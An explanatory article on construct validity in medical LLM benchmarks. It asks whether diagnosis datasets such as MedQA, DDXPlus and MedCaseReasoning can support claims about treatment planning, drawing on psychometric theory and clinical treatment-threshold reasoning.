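# Can a medical AI benchmark built for diagnosis support claims about treatment planning?

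## What is a medical benchmark, and what does construct validity mean?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a question or instruction. Researchers usually test what an LLM can do in medicine with a benchmark, which is a set of test items and a scoring rule that stay the same for every model. Many medical benchmarks test diagnosis by having the model read about a patient and name the disease.

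Suppose a model names the right disease in 90 of 100 diagnostic cases. Treatment planning means producing a specific plan for one patient, with a therapy, a dose, timing, monitoring and a fallback if the therapy fails, and none of the 100 cases required such a plan. A model that knows a great deal about diseases may well know how to treat them, but a hospital director would need separate evidence to conclude that it can. Psychologists have debated since the 1950s what evidence is needed to infer an ability from a test score, a problem they call construct validity.

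### One test item, from patient to score

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) examined the test data used in the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs over five years. Of these papers, 60% used public benchmarks built from medical exams, most often MedQA. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) compiled MedQA from licensing and mock exams for doctors in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, including a test set of 1,273.

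One of its items describes a 27-year-old man who comes to urgent care after three days of pain on urination. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but on a recent trip to Cancun he had unprotected sex with someone he met at a bar. He has type 1 diabetes and an insulin pump. His urine contains white blood cells but no blood, and a urine culture is negative. This kind of short written description of a patient is called a vignette. The model must then choose the most likely cause of his symptoms from four options: *Chlamydia trachomatis* (a sexually transmitted bacterium), the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, the bacterium that causes syphilis, and lupus.

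The exam key gives chlamydia. This is the item's reference answer, the answer the benchmark counts as correct, whatever its source. A model gets one point for picking chlamydia and none for any other choice. Accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of items, so 1,000 right answers on the English test set give an accuracy of 78.6%. Blind guessing among four options would give about 25%. In 2020 the best system that Jin and colleagues tried reached 36.7%. By 2026 the 61 models tested in *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), many of them small, averaged 78.4%. *Medmarks* also describes an older, widely used suite of medical question sets as mostly saturated, meaning that the leading models have little left to gain on it.

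Some MedQA questions go beyond diagnosis and ask for the most appropriate treatment, the next examination or the mechanism behind a condition. One item in the published data for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has burning on urination, then lists four antibiotics. The correct answer is nitrofurantoin. This is closer to treatment, but the model only has to recognize the name of a drug, not give a dose or duration or say what should happen if the symptoms persist. The item about the 27-year-old man does not ask what treatment to give him or whether his girlfriend should be tested.

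### The benchmark as a psychological test

Alaa and colleagues propose that a benchmark works like a psychological test, and they match the two part by part. Their running example of such a test is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s that clinicians use to assess how severe a person's depression is.

| Part | Beck Depression Inventory | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
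| Test subject | A person | An LLM |
| Construct | Severity of depression | Diagnostic reasoning, or medical knowledge |
| Instrument | The questionnaire | The exam questions |
| Score | Total points | Accuracy |
| Inference | "This person is severely depressed" | "This model can diagnose patients" |

A construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure and that nobody can observe directly. Depression and diagnostic reasoning are both examples. The hospital director in the example above kept the same subject, instrument and score but changed the inference in the last row from "can diagnose" to "can plan treatment", which also changed the construct.

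The analogy has limits, especially for exam scores. Licensing exams can indicate a human candidate's readiness because examiners have spent decades refining them against what they know of human performance. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the same questions measure an LLM's readiness. Even for humans, regulators require more than a written exam. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that medical students in the United Kingdom must pass both a multiple-choice knowledge test and a practical assessment of clinical skills. They also warn against assuming that constructs developed for people map fully onto AI systems. A person who can explain a disease can usually also read a drug chart, but it is an open question whether the same is true of a model.

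Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychology researchers carry out the checks that the founders of construct validity recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Benchmark makers can use methods from psychology, but they should not assume that a test is sound because psychologists use it.

### Where construct validity comes from

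Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a test's developers should investigate before they publish it. For some tests the answer was easy. An employer can check whether a block-sorting test picks out good workers by comparing test scores with later work. But for a trait such as anxiety, no single outcome exists that everyone would accept as a measure of it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote the account of construct validity that later work builds on, and defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

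They give the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) If the tester only wants to predict sweaty palms, the .50 is all there is to report. But if the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it might measure academic ambition instead, because ambitious students sweat when they fail. The tester then finds that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although it should if it measured ambition. These results support the anxiety interpretation because it predicted both the correlations with the other anxiety measures and the lack of correlation with class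 and career aims.

Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. They also showed how correlations can put rough bounds on a claim, since the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity, so the creative share is at most 84%. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the creative share is 36%. They expected further studies to narrow the range between these bounds.

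Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A single test can support one inference and fail to support another. Their example was a questionnaire on vocational interests that gives a separate score for each occupation. High engineering scores in college had predicted engineering careers 19 years later. Cronbach and Meehl thought this made the art and management scores only a little more trustworthy, since interest in engineering may settle early while other interests are still shifting. If thirty such scores had all held up, they thought it would be quibbling to doubt the thirty-first. By the same reasoning, good evidence that a benchmark measures diagnosis gives some support to a claim about treatment, but not much until someone has also checked neighboring abilities.

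### The unified view

Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validity as one of four types of validity. The psychologist Samuel Messick dropped this division. In *Validity* (1989), a chapter in a standard handbook of educational measurement, he defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. The earlier types became kinds of evidence for that judgment. His 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes validity as a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. Validity is also a matter of degree and can rise or fall as new findings arrive.

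Messick included actions based on test scores, and their social consequences, in his concept of validity. Some measurement specialists objected that this overloaded the concept, and he answered that values were part of score meaning from the start. The dispute is partly about how broadly to define the word "validity", and a hospital has to consider both what a score means and what happens to patients if staff act on it. On either view, people can look for evidence that MedQA is valid only after someone says what its scores are supposed to show, for example that a model with a high score can plan treatment. The measurement theorist Michael Kane later broke arguments for such claims into a chain of separate inferences.

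### Kinds of evidence

The weakest support is face validity, which means only that the test looks right to a reader. The vignette about the man back from Cancun has face validity as a test of doctoring because it sounds like a case a doctor would see.

Content validity is the extent to which a test's items represent the whole domain it is supposed to sample. Alaa and colleagues cite a 1982 study that compared the Beck Depression Inventory with the nine official criteria for depression at the time. It found that the inventory covered six criteria well, two partly, and one, agitation, not at all. An emergency medicine benchmark that contained only chest pain cases would also have poor content validity.

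To check criterion validity, the tester compares scores with a criterion, which is an outcome outside the test that the construct should predict. If models with higher MedQA scores also diagnose more real patients correctly, that is criterion evidence for MedQA as a test of diagnosis. Alaa and colleagues have tried a comparison of this kind with hospital records. The criterion has to fit the claim, so a claim about treatment plans would need a comparison with something like expert ratings of the plans rather than with correct diagnoses.

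A benchmark has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Two diagnosis benchmarks, for example, should rank models in roughly the same order. A benchmark has discriminant validity if it does not agree closely with measures of different constructs. If a diagnosis benchmark ranked models exactly as a test of summarizing medical notes does, one would suspect that both measure something more general, such as skill with language. Alaa and colleagues apply this reasoning to treatment planning, writing that MedQA's rankings need not predict performance at that task even if MedQA is a valid measure of diagnostic reasoning.

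The abilities that benchmarks are meant to measure are hard to tell apart in practice. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They tested whether one ability score per model predicts its right and wrong answers on a pair of benchmarks as well as two scores do. Using two scores improved the prediction by an average of 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Benchmarks with different labels were therefore no easier to separate than benchmarks with the same label.

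If most abilities rise together, the model that diagnoses best is probably also among the better planners, though Desai and colleagues did not separate out general model ability, which may explain much of the correlation. This doesn't support the hospital director's conclusion, because a correlation can show which model is likely to be better but not whether even the best one writes plans that are safe enough to use. Every model could score far lower on treatment than on diagnosis while the order stayed the same.

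### Two ways a score can mislead

Messick's 1995 article describes two main threats to the meaning of a score, both of which he expected to find in every test. One is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. This can make a test too hard, as in Messick's example of a test of subject knowledge written in such difficult prose that poor readers fail it. Warner and colleagues encountered a form of this problem with LLMs when their first grading program marked some correct choices as wrong because the model had not followed the formatting instructions. Small models and models with extra medical training were the most prone to this, so a ranking based on those grades would have partly measured how well models followed formatting instructions.

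It can also make a test too easy, for example when the wording or format gives the answer away or the test-taker has seen the material before. LLMs are especially likely to have seen the material, because exam questions circulate online and can end up in the text that a model learns from. Answer options also help, since the man with painful urination doesn't arrive at a real clinic with a list of four possible causes, one of them correct. Jin and colleagues removed one wrong option at random from each American question to comply with fair-use rules on copyright, which raised the expected score from guessing from 20% to 25%. The effects of format are not always small. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format was about twice as strong a predictor of how similarly two benchmarks rank models as a shared concept was.

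What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. Having to find the important facts in a long, cluttered patient record is part of the construct in a test of readiness for hospital work, but it would distort the scores on a test of medical knowledge.

Messick's other threat to validity is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out important parts of what it claims to measure. A benchmark that asks only for the name of a disease may cover diagnosis very well. As a measure of treatment planning, however, it leaves out nearly all of the plan, including the choice of therapy, the dose, the monitoring and the fallback. Adding more items of the same kind would make the diagnosis score more precise, but the benchmark would still not test those parts of treatment planning.

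## How do diagnosis, treatment reasoning and clinical decision-making differ?

Diagnosis means finding the condition that best explains a patient's findings. The man in the MedQA vignette has painful urination after a trip to Cancun, and his history, symptoms and urine results point to chlamydia. He needs more from a doctor than that diagnosis. When several conditions could explain the findings, the doctor ranks them in a list called a differential diagnosis.

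Treatment reasoning means weighing which therapies suit a given patient once the doctor knows or suspects the disease. Doctors usually treat chlamydia with the antibiotic doxycycline but avoid it in pregnancy, so a pregnant partner with the same infection would need a different drug. Treatment planning turns the choice into instructions for one person. The man's plan might be 100 mg of doxycycline by mouth twice a day for seven days, no sex until he finishes the course, treatment for his recent partners, a return visit if the pain persists, and a repeat test in about three months.

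In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) wanted AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, to produce plans detailed enough for a clinic to carry out. They write that earlier versions might have suggested only "prescribe an antibiotic".

Clinical decision-making means committing to a course of action under uncertainty. For example, a man tested for chlamydia at an urgent care clinic may go home before his result is ready. The doctor can treat him now on suspicion, or wait for the result and risk that he never comes back. Referring him elsewhere and doing nothing are also clinical decisions.

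Medical educators also use a broader term, management reasoning, for reasoning about testing, treatment, follow-up, patient preferences and resources. *Management Reasoning* (Kryzhanovskaya and Heublein, 2021), a set of notes to a teaching podcast, divides clinical reasoning into diagnostic reasoning and management reasoning. It places treatment reasoning, which educators call "therapeutic reasoning", within management reasoning. But Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Management reasoning scripts* that many people treat "clinical reasoning" and "diagnostic reasoning" as synonyms. Someone who does so could conclude from a model's diagnosis scores alone that it "reasons clinically".

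| | Diagnosis | Treatment reasoning | Clinical decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | History, examination, test results | A known or suspected disease, plus other illnesses, current drugs, allergies and the patient's wishes | All of these, plus how likely each disease is and what the clinic can offer |
| Output | A disease name or a ranked list | A preferred therapy and the reasons for it | An action, such as treating, testing, waiting or referring |
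| Acceptable answers | Often one | Often several | Often several |
| Preferences and local resources | Should not change the answer | Often change it | Often change it |
| Time course | Fixed at a given moment, given enough information | Changes as the patient responds | Often cannot wait for full information |
| How one learns whether the answer was right | A confirming test, or the later course of the illness | Guidelines, expert opinion and the patient's response, none of them conclusive | By judging the choice on what the doctor knew at the time |

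### Why management often has several defensible answers

Educators have studied diagnosis for decades and management for a much shorter time. Cook, Sherbino and Durning (2018) pointed out this imbalance in *Management Reasoning* and described management as mainly setting priorities, making decisions with the patient and monitoring. A longer article with the same main title, by Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019), explains in detail how management differs from diagnosis.

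Cook and colleagues treat diagnosis as a kind of classification. The doctor attaches a label to a pattern of symptoms, signs and test results, and the label is right or wrong, at least in theory. A patient either has a blocked right coronary artery or doesn't, whatever the patient wants or the treatment costs. A management plan combines tests, patient education, treatment and follow-up, and sensible doctors combine them differently. The risks of an operation also vary, because surgeons in one clinic may be more skilled at it than surgeons in another. Cook and colleagues therefore prefer to call plans more or less "reasonable" or "defensible" rather than "correct".

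*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), a trial of doctors working with and without an LLM, gives the example of a 2-centimeter nodule found by chance in a hospital patient's upper lung. Such a nodule has a high chance of being cancer. The right next step might be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or a scheduled one if the health system can reliably arrange it. A patient reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan, and one with a limited life expectancy might just have repeated imaging.

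Each of the four plans in this example is the one good answer in a different situation, so a vignette that fully described the patient's circumstances would rule out some of them. But some choices stay open even then. Hartjes, Richir and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, describe a typical case in which a patient is recovering from a suspected kidney infection and can switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Laboratory cultures show that two drugs, ciprofloxacin and cotrimoxazole, would both work. The supervising doctor prefers cotrimoxazole, because hospitals try to limit their use of ciprofloxacin, but says both have merits and lets the trainee choose. The trainee picks ciprofloxacin, which has fewer side effects and interactions in this patient. A benchmark that accepted only one of the drugs would mark one of these two doctors wrong.

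Treatment plans also change over time in a way that diagnoses mostly don't. A doctor may start treating high blood pressure with diet and exercise, add hydrochlorothiazide if that fails, and later add lisinopril. The later steps don't show that the first one was a mistake. A diagnosis can change because the illness has progressed, and it can become more specific as results come in. Otherwise, as Cook and colleagues argue, it should change only if it was wrong or deliberately provisional.

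Doctors can deal with diagnostic uncertainty by using a vaguer label, such as "shoulder pain" instead of "partial rotator cuff tear". Uncertainty tends to make a management plan longer, however, because the doctor may have to treat two possible illnesses at once or monitor the patient more often. A short essay on the clinical education site CLOSLER, *Management Reasoning*, adds that doctors can sometimes defer a diagnosis but often cannot postpone management.

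Most of this is argument from clinical examples, much of it by one group whose own observations are limited. For the 2022 article, Cook and colleagues studied ten videos of staged visits, none longer than seven minutes, about five conditions. They interpreted the videos using a framework they had developed themselves, and they acknowledge a risk of confirmation bias. In one video, the doctor fluently explained why treatment was needed, recommended one drug, listed its side effects, arranged follow-up and ended the visit without letting the patient speak. The investigators judged this one of the least effective visits, although a written version of the plan might have looked good.

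Trainee doctors provide more direct evidence that a person can reach a correct diagnosis without being able to make a sensible treatment plan. Parsons, Kelleher and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotypes of Management Reasoning Struggle in Postgraduate Medical Education*, interviewed 20 leaders of US training programs about 15 trainees who had needed remedial help with management. Some of these trainees could collect the facts and reach a diagnosis but could not turn it into a plan. One would say that his patient was short of fluid and then continue a treatment that removes fluid. Others made a reasonable first plan but didn't change it, even as a patient visibly got worse and the nurses kept raising the alarm. The study included only trainees already in difficulty, so it can't show how common the gap is among doctors, let alone in LLMs.

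### Exceptions on both sides

A diagnostic question can have more than one right answer. Doctors can mean different things by the same label. Cook and colleagues give the example of fibromyalgia, a condition of chronic widespread pain. Doctors also disagree about how specific a diagnosis should be. One team is content with "pneumonia", while another wants to name the part of the lung or the bacterium. A benchmark maker has to decide which answers to accept.

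Conversely, some treatment questions have a single right answer, or close to it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) discusses patients with a new clot in a deep vein or in the lungs. In randomized trials, the clots very often came back within three months in patients who had little or no treatment, and anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clotting) greatly reduced this risk. There is therefore wide agreement that such patients should take anticoagulants for at least three months unless they have an obvious reason not to, such as active bleeding. An examiner could fairly mark "no treatment" as wrong. After three to six months the risk of another clot falls, and the answer depends on how that risk compares with the patient's risk of bleeding.

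Diagnosis and management differ by degree in how many acceptable answers a question has. They also differ because the right treatment can vary between patients with the same disease, even when each patient has only one right treatment.

### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a way to make this choice in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). They defined a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treatment is expected to do more good than harm.

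The derivation starts from four possible outcomes, since the patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the doctor either treats or doesn't. Each outcome has a value, or utility, which could be measured in years of life or in some other unit. The net benefit *B* is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm *H* is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is *p*, then

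expected gain from treating = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

The gain is zero when *p* × *B* equals (1 − *p*) × *H*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

A doctor should treat a patient only when the probability of disease is above a certain threshold. Suppose two patients each have a 30% probability of the same disease, but the second is at high risk of side effects from treatment. Side effects raise the harm of unnecessary treatment and reduce the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, so the threshold is higher for the second patient.

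| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease | 30% | 30% |
| Net benefit *B* | 9 | 3 |
| Harm *H* | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold *H* / (*H* + *B*) | 1/10 = 10% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Expected gain from treating | 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = +2.0 | 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5 |
| Correct decision | Treat | Do not treat |

Two patients can have the same 30% probability of disease but need opposite decisions. A model that estimated this probability perfectly but applied one rule to everyone at 30% would make the wrong decision for one of them, and the error would not affect its diagnosis score.

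The example also shows why outcomes are a poor guide to whether a decision was right. Of ten patients like the first one, about seven don't have the disease and get only the harm of treatment. Treating all ten is still correct, because nobody could tell in advance which three would benefit. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the 1975 paper, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out that good decisions can have bad results, and vice versa. Kryzhanovskaya and Heublein therefore advise teachers to judge a trainee's argument for a treatment separately from what happened to the patient.

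A low treatment threshold can justify treating a disease that is not the most likely one. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5% means regarding an untreated case as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. If a dangerous infection with that threshold has a probability of 10%, the doctor should treat it, even if two harmless conditions rank above it in the differential diagnosis. A benchmark that gives credit only for the top-ranked disease doesn't test whether a model would recommend treating the infection.

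Patients' values matter too. Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the formula a weight for how bad a patient considers the harm of treatment relative to the harm of the disease. With benefits and harms expressed as rates of bad events, their version is

threshold = weight × rate of treatment harm / (relative risk reduction × rate of bad outcomes in untreated disease)

The relative risk reduction is the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. Suppose a drug seriously harms 2% of the people who take it, 20% of untreated patients with the disease have a bad outcome, and the drug prevents half of those outcomes. A patient who minds the drug's harm and the disease's bad outcome equally has a weight of 1 and a threshold of 2% / (0.5 × 20%) = 20%. A patient who minds the drug's harm twice as much as the bad outcome has a threshold of 40%. If both patients have a 30% probability of disease, the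 first should accept the drug and the second should refuse it, even though they are medically the same.

The model is simpler than most real decisions. Gouvernet and colleagues note that it assumes, among other things, a single possible disease and a single well-defined, effective treatment. They also note that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and struggle to put numbers on utilities. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. These are good reasons not to make clinical decisions by the formula, but the argument about the two patients still holds, because it depends only on benefit and harm differing between people with the same probability of disease.

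### When the diagnosis is certain

If the probability of disease is 100%, it exceeds any treatment threshold, so the formula supports every treatment with a positive net benefit. It doesn't determine which one to choose, because that depends on facts about the patient that may have no bearing on the diagnosis, including allergies, kidney function, other drugs, pregnancy, goals of care and cost. Someone compiling a diagnosis dataset has little reason to record these facts.

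Cook and colleagues work through an invented case in which the diagnosis is not in doubt but the treatment still has to be chosen. A 44-year-old man has newly diagnosed high blood pressure. He is obese, has somewhat raised blood sugar and is allergic to sulfa drugs. His doctor's three leading options are hydrochlorothiazide, lisinopril and amlodipine, but swollen legs or an abnormal potassium level could change that list. The doctor also has to find out whether the man would rather try diet and exercise for a while longer, and assumes without asking that he can afford a drug costing $10 a month and can come back for checks. The doctor expects to settle on hydrochlorothiazide, with a nurse visit in two weeks and a doctor's visit in two months. Because hydrochlorothiazide is chemically related to the sulfa drugs, another doctor might well choose a different treatment.

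Kidney function can matter just as much. Nitrofurantoin, the correct answer for the pregnant woman in the MedQA item, is a poor choice for someone whose kidneys work badly, because too little of it reaches the urine. Practical obstacles can matter too. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* describes a woman with poorly controlled diabetes for whom the medical evidence favors several insulin injections a day. She lives alone with little family support, and her arthritis is too severe for her to inject herself. The textbook treatment would fail, so the doctor has to work out with her what is safe and feasible.

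Doctors can also be sure of a diagnosis without knowing what will happen next, such as whether a patient who has had one clot will have another. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues replace the probability of disease with the risk of the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. If the patient considers that outcome and the harm from treatment equally bad, treatment is worthwhile when the risk exceeds the rate of treatment harm divided by the relative risk reduction. For a drug that prevented 80% of new clots and caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients over the same period, the threshold would be a 2.5% risk of another clot. Many guidelines call a five-year risk above 30% high and a risk of 3% or less low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how these cut-offs were calculated.

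### Where the activities overlap

Ordering a test involves both diagnosis and management. A doctor uses diagnostic reasoning to recognize that more information would make the diagnosis more precise, and management reasoning to decide whether to get it, given the test's costs and risks and the patient's wishes. Cook and colleagues give the example of an MRI scan for new low back pain, which may well show a more specific cause but rarely changes the first steps of treatment, so doctors commonly regard it as wasteful.

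Pauker and Kassirer extended their model to this choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. A doctor who orders every test that might improve the diagnosis will therefore order too many tests.

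Treatment can also help make the diagnosis. If a shadow on a chest X-ray clears up after antibiotics, this supports a diagnosis of pneumonia. Hartjes and colleagues mention doctors who give prednisone for suspected polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory condition that causes muscle pain, or furosemide for suspected heart failure, and watch whether the symptoms ease. Improvement after treatment is imperfect evidence, since some patients would have improved anyway and some drugs relieve more than one disease.

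Doctors can often manage a patient well with only a rough diagnosis. An emergency doctor who has ruled out heart trouble may safely send a patient home with "noncardiac chest pain" without learning what caused the pain. A diagnosis benchmark might give no credit for that answer, even though the decision was sound. In other cases, a vague diagnosis leads to worse treatment. How precise a diagnosis has to be usually depends on what the doctor needs to know to choose among the available options.

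Although diagnosis and management overlap, people can tell questions about them apart in a test. Goh and colleagues had two members of their team independently label each question in their cases as diagnosis, management or recall of facts. They labeled a question about the possible causes of a lung nodule as diagnosis, one about the risk factors for cancer as recall, and one about which of the patient's circumstances should decide the next step as management. The two agreed on every label, which allowed the trial to report separate diagnosis and management scores for the same cases.

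## What do diagnosis datasets contain, and what do their makers say they are for?

Most public diagnosis datasets contain no questions about management, unlike the cases that Goh and colleagues used. Some makers never recorded treatments, and others removed the treatment questions from their source material. A few makers also state what their scores cannot show.

### No treatment in the fields

*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of about 1.3 million synthetic patients, intended for building systems that question a patient and then suggest diagnoses. For each patient, the researchers drew an age and sex from New York State census data and decided at random whether the patient had recently traveled. They then drew one of 49 diseases, all connected with cough, sore throat or breathing problems. Next, they drew symptoms and "antecedents" (medical history and risk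 factors) using probabilities from a company's medical knowledge base. A commercial diagnosis program used this information to produce a differential diagnosis with a score for each disease.

A DDXPlus record contains the patient's age, sex, region or recent travel, an average of about ten symptoms and three antecedents, the true disease and the differential diagnosis. It has no field for treatment, so nobody can use the dataset to check a model's choice of drug. Fansi Tchango and colleagues write that a doctor who has settled on a differential either orders examinations to narrow it down or prescribes a treatment immediately, but the records end before that decision.

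The scores in the differential are a program's scores, rescaled to add up to 1, and only look like the probabilities that a treatment threshold requires. The team also capped the rates of three very common conditions, which would have made up more than half of the patients, and raised the rates of very rare diseases to 10% so that they would appear often enough. This is sensible for training a program to recognize 49 diseases, but a doctor who took these frequencies as real would overestimate the rare diseases and might treat patients who fall below the threshold.

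According to the paper's statement on use, the dataset is for research, and nobody should put a model trained on it into a real-world system before rigorously evaluating the model and checking that it suits the population it will serve. The statement does not mention treatment planning, but the dataset cannot support claims about treatment because it contains no treatments to score.

### Filtering out the treatment questions

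In *MeDxAgent*, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark MeDxBench by pooling 4,421 cases from five public datasets. They kept cases that pair a patient description with a diagnosis and removed those about "medical knowledge, treatment recommendations, or other non-diagnostic tasks". They also removed duplicates, very short descriptions and cases that required looking at an image.

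| Source | Material | Items before | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | Online and expert-written vignettes | 200 | 200 |
| DiagnosisArena | Journal case reports | 915 | 897 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | about 194,000 | 847 |
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams | about 12,000 | 1,489 |
| PubMed cases | Case reports chosen by physicians | 988 | 988 |

The exam collections shrank most. About one in eight MedQA items remained, and fewer than one in 200 MedMCQA items. These totals reflect all the rules combined, so they don't show how many of the removed items were about treatment.

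These rules exclude the MedQA question about an antibiotic for a pregnant woman but allow the one about the man back from Cancun. A MedQA score therefore provides a little evidence about choosing treatments, while a MeDxBench score provides none, even though a third of its cases come from MedQA. Someone who knows only where a benchmark's cases came from could easily miss this difference.

Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a stricter filter for ROUNDS-Bench, a set of 468 cases from two exam collections and two collections of clinical cases. They wanted to isolate diagnostic reasoning from treatment and prognosis, so they wrote two yes-or-no prompts for screening each item:

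- Does the question ask for the most likely diagnosis, given the clinical presentation? Questions about causes, treatments, mechanisms or the best next step in management fail.
- Are the answer options names of diseases? Symptoms, tests, mechanisms and treatments fail.

An item had to pass both checks. Even the chlamydia question might fail on a strict reading, because it asks for a cause and three of its four options are bacteria.

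ROUNDS-Bench compares a model's diagnostic accuracy when it is given the whole record with its accuracy when it has to request the information piece by piece. Across 15 models, accuracy was 12.75 percentage points lower on average when the model had to request information. In that version, a model can request the history, the physical examination or a test, or give a final diagnosis. It cannot start treatment based on a suspected diagnosis, as a doctor in urgent care might. The paper's full title ends with "for Clinical Decision Support", but the result is about gathering evidence for a diagnosis, which is only one of the tasks a doctor might want support with.

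Filtering out drug-choice questions makes a diagnosis score easier to interpret, but the score then covers only diagnosis. If a benchmark mixes the two, a low score could come from weakness at either.

### What case reports leave out

Many of these cases began as case reports, which are articles in which doctors describe one patient, or occasionally a few. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned such reports into the 14,489 diagnostic cases in *MedCaseReasoning*. They started with 98,994 free-access reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential". An LLM rewrote each one as a teaching case with a presentation, the doctors' diagnostic reasoning and a final diagnosis. They then dropped reports that had major gaps, discussed fewer than two plausible alternatives or never named a final diagnosis. A second LLM checked for invented details and cases nobody could reasonably solve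 from the presentation.

The rewriting instructions allowed only facts known before the doctors had formed a working list of possible diagnoses, so treatment that followed the diagnosis is usually left out. Treatment that came earlier can remain. In the paper's own example, a 47-year-old woman has a small mass in her left breast, and a biopsy shows an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The presentation ends with her decision to have the whole breast removed. The model must then name the tumor, which turns out to be a rare sebaceous carcinoma. The biggest treatment decision in the case is already given in the question, and a model can get full credit without considering whether that decision was a good one.

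Wu and colleagues say MedCaseReasoning is for measuring how well a model's reasoning matches clinicians' diagnostic reasoning and for training models to reason better. One limitation they list is that each case captures a single moment, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis as test results and responses to treatment come in. They neither propose treatment planning as a use nor rule it out.

SDBench (Nori and colleagues, 2025) tests sequential diagnosis, in which a model asks questions and orders tests before it commits to a diagnosis. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven earlier benchmarks and found that only SDBench scored the cost of the tests a model ordered. SDBench therefore covers a part of management reasoning that a plain diagnosis score misses, but the final answer it requires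 is still a diagnosis, not a treatment.

Sanghvi and colleagues object that SDBench's simulated source of information can use the true diagnosis to make up findings that are not in the case report. They worry that this gives the answer away. In a test of treatment, made-up findings would cause a different problem, because an invented kidney result could change which drug is right.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* also notes that authors write case reports after the diagnosis is known. They therefore know which findings mattered, and can leave out others that the doctors had to consider at the time. Cases are selected because they are worth teaching or publishing, so rare diseases are common among them. In MeDxBench, which mixes case reports with exam questions, 2,360 of the 4,113 disease labels are for conditions that affect fewer than one person in 2,000.

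Case reports also tend to end with a definite diagnosis, unlike many real visits. The same paper uses 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymized hospital records. The most frequent main diagnosis at discharge was "chest pain", at 7.4%. Doctors still had to decide what to do for those patients, but a dataset that accepts only named diseases would exclude their visits and so omit some of the hardest management decisions.

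Hospital records also contain some hindsight, because doctors write the history section of a discharge summary after the fact and often state the diagnosis in it. The team therefore had an LLM rewrite each history as it would have read when the patient arrived.

### Limits that the makers state

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, used MIMIC-IV to build a benchmark of 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission to hospital. A model sees what was on record at the time of admission and lists the patient's diagnoses in its own words. The paper includes a datasheet, a structured description of where a dataset came from and how people should use it. It lists three intended uses:

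- testing how well models generate diagnoses from the evidence available at admission
- studying errors in the diagnosis labels, and later information that slips into the inputs
- auditing models whose makers trained them on discharge diagnoses

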